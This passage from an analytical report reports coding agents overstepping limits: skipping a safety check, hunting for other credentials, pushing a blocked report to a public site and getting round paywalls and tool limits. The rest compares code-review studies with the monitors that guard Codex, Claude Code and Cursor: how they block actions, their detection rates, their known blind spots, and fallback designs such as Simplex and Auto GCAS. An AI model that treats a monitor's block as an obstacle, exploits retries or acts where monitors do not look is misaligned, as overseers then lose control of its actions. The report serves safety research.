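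Bouraffa and colleagues also surveyed 121 contributors to these projects. Among those who answered as reviewers, 44% said they were more likely to make suggestions to a first-time contributor, compared with 25% for a member of the organisation. This may be because showing a newcomer the right line is quicker than explaining the convention behind it. The preference can't be confirmed from the GitHub records, because newcomers count as contributors once they have made their first contribution. If the preference is real, it may also apply to coding agents, since an agent that starts each session with no memory of the project is much like a newcomer.

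### What a fix costs the reviewer

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Meta built to spare reviewers and code authors the work of writing fixes. When a human reviewer comments on a change, a classifier decides whether the comment calls for new code. If it does, a model writes a fix, and Meta's software checks that the fixed code builds and passes its tests. The code's author can then apply the fix, change it or ignore it.

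Late in 2024, Meta ran two randomised trials that compared fixes written by GPT-4o with no AI fixes. In the first, both code authors and reviewers saw the fixes. In the second, the fixes were collapsed for reviewers, but they could open them.

| Measure | Reviewers saw the fixes | Fixes collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time in review | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.4% (p = 0.86) |
| Time reviewers spent looking at the change | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.2% (p = 0.66) |
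| Time from publishing to closing | +3.0% (p = 0.095) | +0.3% (p = 0.67) |
| Actionable comments whose AI fix the author applied | 10.7% | 10.5% |

The figure for looking time is uncertain. The paper's table gives 6.7%, but its text gives 5.5% with a p-value of 0.029. The numbers in the text are the same as those for time in review, so they look like a copying error.

Reviewers slowed down because they felt responsible for the fixes. Engineers told the team they had to vet the AI's code before they could accept a change. Most of that effort was wasted, since authors applied only about a fifth of the fixes they saw. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the count misses fixes that authors reworked before using. Once the fixes were out of the reviewers' way, the slowdown disappeared and authors accepted about as many fixes as before.

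Maddila and colleagues conclude that reviewers probably shouldn't take on fixing authors' code. Their trials support the narrower claim that reviewers shouldn't have to check every draft fix. The researchers didn't compare AI fixes with fixes that reviewers wrote by hand in either trial, and they measured time and acceptance but not whether more faults got through.

Google has a similar system, in which reviewers approve the AI's fix before the author sees it. Maddila and colleagues point out that Google published how often reviewers approved these fixes but not how much time the approvals took. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers at Google used such fixes to address 7.5% of reviewers' comments.

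GPT-4o is now outdated, and so are these acceptance rates. Within the study, Meta's own models raised the share of actionable comments with an applied fix from 10.5% to 16.1% and then 19.8%, though there was no control group. The effect on reviewers may last longer, because it came from their sense of responsibility as much as from the quality of the code. A person who has to approve a monitor's edits to an agent's actions would have the same reason to read every edit.

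### What happens to security comments

Few of the GitHub suggestions fixed defects, so research on security comments is a closer comparison to a safety monitor's work. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, searched 432,585 review comments from four projects in the OpenStack and Qt communities and found 539 in which a reviewer had pointed out a security defect. Developers resolved 65.9% of these defects and left 29.9% unresolved. For the rest, they promised a later fix that the researchers couldn't trace.

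| What the reviewer did | Comments | Defects resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a fix and proposed a specific solution | 251 | 81.3% |
| Asked for a fix without saying how | 39 | 61.5% |
| Only pointed out the defect | 210 | 59.5% |

The other 39 comments advised the developer to ignore the defect. Proposed solutions ranged from advice to complete code snippets, so the top row mixes critiques with suggested edits. Insisting on a fix seems to have achieved little unless the reviewer also explained how to make it, although 39 comments are too few to be sure.

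The gap of about 20 points between the top row and the others is too large to be chance, but part of it probably comes from differences in the defects. Reviewers can propose a solution most easily when the problem has an obvious one. Developers resolved 80% of resource leaks, often by adding code to release the resource, but only 4 of 11 deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. "Resolved" also doesn't always mean fixed, because Yu and colleagues included defects in changes that the developer abandoned.

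In the 97 cases where a defect was left unfixed and someone gave a reason, the most common reasons were that it wasn't worth fixing now (44 cases) and that the developer and reviewer disagreed (33).

*Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) tracked security concerns in two projects, the encryption library OpenSSL and the programming language PHP. The table combines the counts for both.

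| Outcome | Share of 309 concerns |
|---|---|
| Fixed in the same pull request | 37% |
| Fix attempted, but the pull request failed | 4% |
| Developers agreed to fix it in another pull request | 14% |
| No agreement on a solution | 19% |
| Dismissed as a false concern | 11% |
| Dismissed as an acceptable design choice | 10% |
| No response | 5% |

The fix rate is lower than in the study by Yu and colleagues partly because Charoenwet and colleagues counted later fixes separately. The projects merged code despite 23 concerns for which nobody had agreed on a solution. They also merged code with another 23 concerns that developers had agreed to fix elsewhere, but the researchers couldn't confirm that all of those fixes were made. These 46 concerns are 15% of the total.

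Unlike a reviewer's comment, a monitor's block would at least have held these changes back, but it wouldn't have settled what to do next. In one OpenSSL review, everyone agreed that a concern about checking certificates was valid, but they disagreed on the solution, and the project eventually merged the code unchanged. An overseer with the authority to edit could have chosen a solution.

The dismissed concerns are a reason to ask the author first. One PHP reviewer worried that some code would leak sensitive data. The developer explained that the message gave only the type of a value, not the value itself, and the reviewer agreed. If reviewers had rewritten whatever worried them, about one in nine of those rewrites would have been over a false concern.

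Automated reviewers make many more comments that developers don't want. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites research by Lin and colleagues in which developers rejected 56.3% of 31,073 comments from the AI review tool CodeRabbit. Some were false positives, while others repeated an earlier point, went beyond the scope of the change, or conflicted with the developer's intent or the project's usual practice. Developers may have been wrong to reject some of them, and most code review comments have nothing to do with safety. Still, if the tool had edited the code directly, developers would not have wanted more than half of its edits.

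### How coding agents' pull requests change

Coding agents now submit their own pull requests, which gives researchers a rough view of how AI authors and reviewers interact. Reviewers often give no feedback. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that 7,408 of 33,596 agent pull requests (22%) received reviewer feedback. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests (also 22%).

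Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, looked at what changed between submission and merging. They collected 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025, and 567 that the same developers made without it. Projects merged 475 of the Claude Code pull requests (83.8%) and 516 of the others (91.0%). Of the 475, 261 were merged as submitted and 214 were revised first. The human pull requests needed revision about as often.

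Of the 214 revised pull requests, 102 needed bug fixes, 62 needed changes to documentation, 58 to code structure and 50 to style. Many needed more than one kind of change. Some bugs came from code that handled errors too leniently. In one case, the original code only issued a warning when a file operation failed, and a later commit made the program stop instead. Other revisions depended on knowing the project's routine, such as raising a version number before a release.

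Claude was credited as a co-author of the revisions in 88 of the 214 pull requests and in 298 of the 873 revision commits, so people seem to have written most of the changes themselves. This is a rough estimate because developers can use an agent without crediting it. Watanabe and colleagues also counted all later commits, whether or not a review comment had prompted them, and some of those commits probably came from the developer who ran the agent.

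In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) examined a larger sample of 3,940 merged pull requests from four coding agents, mostly from the first half of 2025. On average, agents wrote 78.8% of the commits in each pull request, and 54.1% of the pull requests had no detectable human commits. These figures include the original submission, so they don't contradict the lower share that Watanabe and colleagues found among revisions.

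Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also traced 263 fixes made to agent-written code within 30 days of merging. The agent that wrote the code also wrote 69.6% of the fixes, a human wrote 27.4%, and a different agent wrote 3.0%. These fixes came after the review was over, so they weren't replies to a reviewer.

Reviewers' comments to agents often supply knowledge of the project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study by Khelifi and colleagues, who found that people intervened in a smaller share of agent pull requests than of human ones. When they did, they mostly gave guidance, such as enforcing the project's conventions or explaining its particular circumstances. A critique works well here because the agent can write the code and lacks only the information.

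Meta's experience suggests the same for a model that writes the fix. In one example, GPT-4o wrote a working fix that used an outdated function, while the models Meta had trained on its own code used the newer function its engineers prefer. An overseer that rewrites an agent's actions would need the same local knowledge.

Guiding an agent takes reviewers' time too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code, though the difference could come from the kinds of tasks people give to AI.

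Projects often reject agents' pull requests without explaining why. Of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests, 59 had no explanation. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that reviewers closed 38.8% of security-related pull requests without giving a reason. Like a bare denial, an unexplained rejection leaves the agent, and the developers who might improve it, to guess what was wrong.

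### Who checks the reviewer's version

When a reviewer describes a problem and the author fixes it, the reviewer can check the result, but if the reviewer writes the fix, the author has to check it. GitHub requires the author to accept a suggested change, and Meta adds automated builds and tests. If an overseer edits an agent's action and runs it at once, nobody checks the new version unless the system's designers have added a check.

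Code authors don't always check reviewers' suggestions carefully. In the survey by Bouraffa and colleagues, 54% of those who had submitted pull requests said they were more likely to accept a suggestion from a member of the organisation, while 9% said the same of a first-time contributor. Experienced members probably do make better suggestions, but an author who trusts the person will tend to read the code less carefully. In the study by Yu and colleagues, authors also followed bad or at least risky advice. When reviewers recommended ignoring a security defect, developers ignored it in 36 of 39 cases. An agent trained to follow instructions might accept its overseer's edits even more readily.

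Human review of agents' code is also often limited. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), by Duma and colleagues, notes that checking AI suggestions adds to developers' mental load. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues quote the same team's finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no recorded human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that when people do get involved, they often steer the agent instead of reviewing its code independently. A developer who has told the agent how to solve a problem is partly the author of the solution, so is less likely to question it. Having a second AI review the code may not help much if it runs on the same model and makes the same mistakes.

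*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* found that reviewers merged some agent code with serious flaws, such as command injection, which lets an attacker run their own commands, but rejected other pull requests over inconsistent style or missing tests. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent and human code merged into the same projects over the same period. The odds of needing a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agent code. Both rates were low across the full sample, at 3.7% of agent pull requests and 2.3% of human ones, though the method misses some fixes.

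Among pull requests in the same project that changed a similar number of files, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix after merging. Difficult tasks probably cause both the extra commits and the later faults, so the extra commits themselves may do no harm. A monitor could still ask a person to look after a long series of revisions, even when the latest version passes its checks.

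A safety system could also borrow the suggested change from code review. The overseer would propose an edit, the monitor would check the edited action, and the agent would have a chance to object before anything ran. In the clinic example, the agent could point out the names on the chart before the edited report went out. An agent with unsafe intent could also argue for keeping the names in, so the overseer should consider its objection, but the objection alone shouldn't be enough to restore the original action.

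## What coding agents in use do after a block

A suggested change on GitHub takes effect only if the author accepts it. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Cursor's code editor handle flagged actions differently. In each, a monitor blocks the action, explains why, and lets the agent try something else. The companies' published figures show agents revising their own actions in daily work, although each company mostly measured its own product.

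In all three products, an automated monitor replaces a person clicking "approve". Without it, many users would realistically have no monitor at all. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that some Codex users at OpenAI avoided the clicking by turning the protection off altogether, and a sizeable minority wrote an exception for every command starting with "python". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests but only 61% of the plans Claude showed them.

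### What the monitor reviews

Most actions never reach the monitor. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without network access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a review starts only when the agent asks to do something outside the sandbox, such as open a new website or edit a file in another folder. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a review, because users can undo the edits. Its monitor checks most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. Cursor also uses a sandbox, along with lists of permitted commands, and its monitor reviews actions that neither covers.

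The three monitors get different information. In Codex, the monitor is a second Codex agent. It receives a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request. It doesn't see the first agent's private reasoning. It can look up missing facts but rarely does.

Claude Code's monitor isn't shown the agent's prose or the tools' outputs. When Anthropic included them in a test, the monitor became worse at catching agents that overstepped. It missed the fewest cases when Anthropic withheld the user's messages along with the prose and outputs, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since given it a few more facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

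Cursor's monitor is a small model that can open and search files before it decides. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, give the example of a command that may be safe or unsafe depending on the contents of the script it runs.

A monitor that reads more can judge an action better, but it also reads more text that an attacker or the agent could have written to mislead it. In the clinic example, Cursor's monitor could open the report and find the patients' names, while Claude Code's might see only the destination and the user's request.

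### What the agent is told, and when a person steps in

All three monitors return a critique rather than write a replacement action. Codex gives the agent the monitor's reasons, with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect means. The agent may continue only with a "materially safer alternative" and must otherwise stop and ask the user. Claude Code returns the denial as if it were the tool's result, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without bypassing the block. In Cursor, the agent gets an explanation and can narrow the action, pick another tool or skip the risky step.

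Codex also notifies the agent when the monitor times out, with a note that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. Without that note, the agent might abandon a good approach.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent receives | Reasons and a warning against workarounds | Reason and a warning against workarounds | Explanation |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | No fixed limit given |
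| At the limit | The current turn ends | The user approves actions by hand | Not applicable |

Claude Code had the same limits at launch, and Anthropic still listed them in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. If nobody is there to approve actions because the agent is running inside another program, Claude Code ends the process.

The second limit works differently in the two products. At Anthropic's false positive rate of 0.4%, a Claude Code session would collect 20 mistaken blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions, so a long enough run will be referred to a person even if the agent does nothing wrong. Codex counts only recent reviews, and ten denials in 50 would be a rate of 20%, so its limit catches frequent denials without penalising long sessions. An agent that occasionally attempts something unsafe over several days would be more likely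 to reach Claude Code's limit than Codex's.

Users can also let the agent retry a denied action. In Codex, the user can select the action and approve one retry, but the monitor reviews it again with the approval as context and may still deny it. In Claude Code, the user can mark the action for retry, and the agent gets a message that it may try again.

According to Anthropic, the user can't override a "hard" rule, such as the monitor's built-in one against sending data to outsiders, but can override a "soft" rule by asking for the exact action it blocks. For example, a request to "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite a project's shared history, but a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't. An agent blocked by a soft rule can therefore ask the user to approve the specific action, which is usually better than guessing at another route.

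### How often a long run meets a denial

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the monitor reviewed the other 720. It approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

Seven denials in 10,000 actions is a rate of 0.07%. If denials are independent, the formula from the first section gives a 50% chance of at least one denial in a run of 1,000 actions and a 94% chance in a run of 4,000. Three in 10,000 actions led to a question for the user, so a run of 1,000 actions has a 26% chance of stopping for that reason. Letting the agent revise therefore roughly halves the share of 1,000-action runs that need a person. OpenAI warns that the ratios depend on the work and the settings.

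The other companies measure blocks differently. Cursor's monitor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak don't give the share of actions that reach the monitor, so the share of all actions blocked is unknown. They report that some large customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses Claude Code, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial.

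Cursor's 4% is about four times the share of reviewed actions that Codex's monitor denies, but this doesn't show that Cursor is stricter, because each product filters out a different set of easy cases before the review.

### How many unsafe actions get through

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detection rates for their monitors. Cursor tested its monitor on 6,122 labelled actions from its own developers' sessions and on invented dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak report no overall accuracy.

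| Monitor | Test | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Invented cases of an agent overstepping | 90.3% |
| Codex | Invented cases of planted instructions | 99.3% |
| Codex | Runs from a hard monitoring benchmark | 96.1% |
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 83% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 94.3% |
| Claude Code | Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 89% |
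| Claude Code | Apollo Research's invented attacks, after fixes | 93% |

Some of these rates depend on favorable ways of counting. The 99.3% covers only attacks that run external code, leak secrets or upload data. Including deletions and data tampering lowers it to 90.2%, although OpenAI considers most of the extra misses too minor to block. The 96.1% counts a run as caught if the monitor would have denied any action in it, even if the harmful action had already gone through.

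The lowest rate comes from the only test on real unsafe actions. It is also the least precise, because the test covered only 52 actions. The monitor missed about nine of them, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a set of proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

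Anthropic could have had fewer misses by accepting more false alarms. Its monitor first applies a quick filter, then reasons at length about whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the real unsafe actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, or 85 in every 1,000. The second stage cuts those 85 false alarms to four but raises the misses to 17%. A false alarm does little harm when the agent can revise its own action, which is a reason to tolerate more of them, but 85 retries would still slow the agent down and give it many chances to abandon a good plan.

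Retries also make an inconsistent monitor more dangerous. If a monitor approves an unsafe action 60% of the time and each verdict is independent, an agent that proposes the action twice gets it approved at least once 84% of the time. At Cursor, Gomes and McPeak ran the same cases repeatedly to find ones where the verdict kept changing, for example six approvals and four blocks. They treated such cases as a sign of vague rules and tightened the rules.

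Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents with and without a monitor, running each of 72 scenarios ten times with instructions planted in the material the agent reads. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded without a monitor and 5.83% with Auto-review, a fall of about 69%. Against recent Claude models, 0.09% succeeded without a monitor and none with auto mode. Because the Claude agents resisted nearly every attack on their own, the test provides very little evidence about how well auto mode works. The test used the July 2026 versions, and OpenAI updated Auto-review soon afterwards.

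All these tests concern agents that overstep, make mistakes or follow an attacker's text. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the monitor doesn't check. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk, including checks on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic likewise tuned its monitor to catch overstepping and honest mistakes, because it has examples of those.

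### Whether the denied actions were unsafe

A denial rate doesn't measure how many denials were correct. The denied action never runs, so nobody sees what it would have done. Employees of the company that built the monitor, or another model, nearly always judge it from the transcript instead.

When OpenAI compared its monitor's verdicts with users' decisions, the monitor denied 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. In the snapshot, it denied 7 of 720, or about 1%. These rates are so close that users might well have approved nearly every action the monitor denied, which would mean that either most denials are false alarms or users approve unsafe actions.

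Anthropic's figures support the second explanation. The company had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user. Still, a user's approval is a poor test of whether an action was safe.

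The result also matters for the limits described above, because once an agent has used up its retries, the system asks a person, who may approve the action the monitor blocked. A user who gets only one such request a day, each following three denials, has more reason to read it than a tester on the fiftieth prompt, but Anthropic didn't test that situation.

Outside labels are rare, but BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises one test in which Claude Opus judged 253 Claude Code actions and people verified the judgements.

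| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 27 | 115 |
| Harmless | 22 | 89 |

The monitor let through 81% of the unsafe actions, and nearly half of its blocks were wrong. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the test placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other to make the boundary hard to find, and it used an early version of auto mode. The published rates imply that Claude Code let through 51 of the 115 missed actions without consulting the monitor, so no response to a flag, whether an edit, a revision or a substitute, can help with those.

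### Hooks that rewrite a tool call

The monitors themselves don't edit actions, but Claude Code lets customers add programs, called hooks, that can. Claude Code runs each hook at a set point, such as just before a tool call. According to Anthropic, a hook that runs then can allow the call, deny it, ask the user, or replace the call's input. Replacing the input is an overseer edit, and it is available in a widely used product.

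By default, the agent isn't told. If the hook allows the call and gives a reason, the reason goes to a log the agent doesn't read. The hook's author can add a separate note, which the agent receives with the tool's result.

An example in Anthropic's developer documentation shows why such a note can matter. The program changes every shell command that mentions the temporary folder so that it uses a subfolder instead. The edit is small and sensible, but it applies only to shell commands. If the agent saves a file with a shell command and then opens it with the file-reading tool, it will look in the original folder and find nothing. It might conclude that the command had failed and run it again.

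When a hook edits an agent's tool call, Claude Code applies the customer's permission rules to the edited call. If the hook asks the user for approval, the user sees the edited call too. However, the automated monitor may already have reviewed the agent's original call. If a hook then changes the call without returning a permission decision, Claude Code can deny the edited call and tell the agent that a hook changed it after the review.

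The agent can then propose the edited call itself. The monitor reviews that version, and Claude Code ignores any further changes from the hook, so the action that runs is the one the monitor approved. This resembles a suggested change in code review, since the agent sees the edit and can adopt it or do something else. However, some kinds of hook can change shell commands and file edits without triggering the denial.

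If a hook crashes, takes too long or has a misspelled path, Claude Code by default proceeds with the agent's original call, subject to its other checks. For example, if the public health office used a hook to remove patient tables from anything the agent published, and that hook failed, the call would proceed with the full table. Customers can change a setting so that a failed hook blocks the call. Claude Code already blocks an action when its own monitor produces no usable verdict.

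There seem to be no published figures on how often customers use hooks to rewrite calls or how well the agents perform afterwards. The feature shows that overseer edits are practical for simple, predictable changes, such as redirecting a file path, but not that a hook could rewrite a report.

### Treating the block as an obstacle

In practice, self-revision fails mainly when the agent keeps the goal the monitor objected to and looks for another way to reach it. Trębacz and colleagues attribute this to developers training the agent to finish the task, which pushes it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The theory predicts this incentive to avoid flags.

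Anthropic's internal log contains several examples from before auto mode. When one agent's attempt to release software failed a safety check, it tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another got an error because it lacked access to a system, and began searching the computer for other credentials. Under auto mode, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The monitor blocked that attempt and prompted the user for instructions.

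The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October. It describes four kinds of behaviour:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It reached data that a website had restricted to users with an access token or to paying users.
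- It got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that, in most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year, but it still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

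These cases are only partly comparable to a monitor's denial. A paywall or a tool's limit stops the agent without indicating which outcome is forbidden, so it resembles a bare denial more than a critique. In Codex and Claude Code, a blocked agent receives an instruction not to look for a way around the block. That instruction may prevent many workarounds, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a comparison of agents' behavior with and without it.

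Anthropic also described agents overstepping in this way in its system card, or published report, for Claude Opus 4.6. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found that model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions.

Most completions never run into a restriction, so that rate understates how often agents work around the restrictions they do meet. If an agent were denied as often as Codex was in OpenAI's snapshot, seven times in 10,000 actions, and worked around a restriction once in 10,000, it would be working around one denial in seven. The two figures come from different companies and count different things, and 0.01% is an upper limit, so the real share could be far lower. Reporting workarounds as a share of blocks would be more useful.

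OpenAI's figures have the same gap. In the company's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution by itself after more than half of denials. It may do this by proposing something the monitor approves, or by going back into the sandbox, where the monitor reviews nothing. These records may therefore not distinguish a real improvement from an undetected workaround. OpenAI watches for attempts to game the monitor and stops runs with repeated denials, but it hasn't said how many attempts it found.

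After the block in the clinic example, the agent might publish the report without the appendix, or publish the complete report at an address the monitor doesn't recognise as public. Both would count as a successful continuation. Someone independent of the company would need to see the user's request, the blocked action and the action that followed to tell them apart. None of the three companies has published a set of cases with this information.

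Anthropic doesn't rely on self-revision where a workaround would be most serious. When its classifier for escapes from test environments, mentioned earlier, flags an action, the agent gets no second attempt.

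## Systems in use that hand over to a simpler substitute

A system that doesn't let the agent try again can end the task or have something else act in the agent's place. Engineers have used substitutes for decades, often in machines that can't simply stop, such as aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general approach, in which a check runs while the machine operates and changes any command that would make it unsafe.

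### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the version that switches to a separate backup. The primary controller does the real work. It may be a pilot, a neural network or a complicated program, and nobody has proved it safe. The backup controller does much less, but is usually simple enough for engineers to verify. At each step:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The software predicts the state the machine would reach by carrying it out.
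3. It checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If so, the command runs. If not, the backup takes over.

The check in step 3 is stricter than asking whether anything has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no braking system could save it. A car with speed v and maximum braking a can stop within a distance d only if

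v² / (2a) ≤ d

At 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks. If a check finds 26 metres left, the car has to brake at once, because by the next check it would have only 24.

Switching early reduces capability. If the engineers require room for twice the stopping distance in case the road is wet, the highest permitted speed falls by about 29% at every distance from the wall, even for a driver who would always have braked in time.

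The safety proof doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without redoing the proof. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), at NASA's Langley Research Center, describe Simplex as an emerging way to use unverified AI software in safety-critical systems.

Engineers can work out all the recoverable states of a simple machine in advance. For a complex one, the software simulates the backup from the predicted state and checks whether it ends in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as a parked car, an aircraft flying in circles or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. Longer simulations are less reliable because small errors in the model grow.

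Engineers also have to decide when the primary controller gets control back. If the system switches back as soon as the danger has passed, it may keep alternating between controllers, which can wear out parts. A "latched" system stays on the backup until a separate condition is met, such as a person resetting it.

In the clinic example, the fallback is to save the report as a private draft. The fallback has to take over before the agent publishes the report, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. But if it took over whenever the agent opened a file of patient data, the agent would rarely finish a report.

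### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to NASA, it warns the pilot before taking over and returns control once the aircraft clears the terrain.

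Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The pilot did not respond to the cockpit warning or the instructor's radio calls. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked its requirements in an unexpected order: first do no harm, then do not interfere, then prevent collisions. The system must not take over during a landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could be dangerous, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a lower level of protection or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues say this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance.

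In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to decide how late the system should act. The designers then counted an automatic recovery as free of nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would already have acted. One pilot said a single false automatic recovery, or "fly-up", would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

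Air Combat Command reports that tests completed in 2010 produced 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights without a failure, so the true failure rate under the test conditions is probably below 0.2%. The rate of nuisance fly-ups in ordinary service is harder to find.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count of saves as 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, but the page is undated and its count is probably old. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022), which draws on information from the Air Force Safety Center, lists 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved. The laboratory also says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths that occur when a pilot flies into the ground, but this is the developer's estimate, not a rate measured in service.

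In May 2023, an F-16 in South Korea partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024). Within half a minute, the navigation system, parts of the pilot's display and Auto GCAS had all failed. The pilot couldn't find the horizon in cloud and ejected 710 feet above the ground, and the crash destroyed the aircraft. The investigators blamed the weather together with the power fault's effect on the instruments. They judged that the accident would have been preventable without either factor, according to Pacific Air Forces' *Air Force releases findings on 2023 Osan Air Base F-16C mishap*. Auto GCAS didn't cause the crash, but this backup was unavailable when the pilot most needed it because the fault that disabled the pilot's instruments had disabled it too.

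### AI services that switch to a weaker model

Some AI companies pass flagged requests to a less capable model. Their main worry is a user who wants help with something dangerous, whereas the substitution considered so far guards against an agent with unsafe intent. The companies choose the weaker model because it can give less help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and they needn't consider it more honest or careful.

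| First model | What the safeguard flags | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Possible help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The request stops, and the user can continue with Sonnet 4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | Suspicious cyber activity | GPT-5.2 answers |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 (2026) | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
| | Much biology that could serve good or harmful ends, and some work on developing advanced AI | Opus 5 answers |
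| | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | The request stops |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | The same topics as for the Fable models | The same as for the Fable models |

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* gives the terms for Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* gives those for Codex, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives those for Opus 5.5. OpenAI hasn't always used a substitute. In an example it published for the later GPT-5.5, the default model replies to a flagged request with a notice suggesting that the user rephrase the request or seek authorisation.

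Whether a model is an acceptable substitute depends on the type of risk. Anthropic lets Opus 5 answer the biology questions that it doesn't let Fable answer, but sends offensive cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also hands over to Opus 4.8 when its own safeguards flag a cybersecurity request.

#### False positives

All of these safeguards flag some harmless requests. Sonnet 4.5's filters could react to encoded text, including the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of code, which coding agents see all the time. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said at the model's launch that it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the filters, and by half since May 2025.

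OpenAI expected to reroute a very small portion of Codex traffic, but warned that legitimate security work, and work unrelated to security, might trigger the switch. Some checks initially applied to whole accounts, but OpenAI planned to check single requests instead in most cases. Affected users could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining an access programme that requires individuals to verify their identity.

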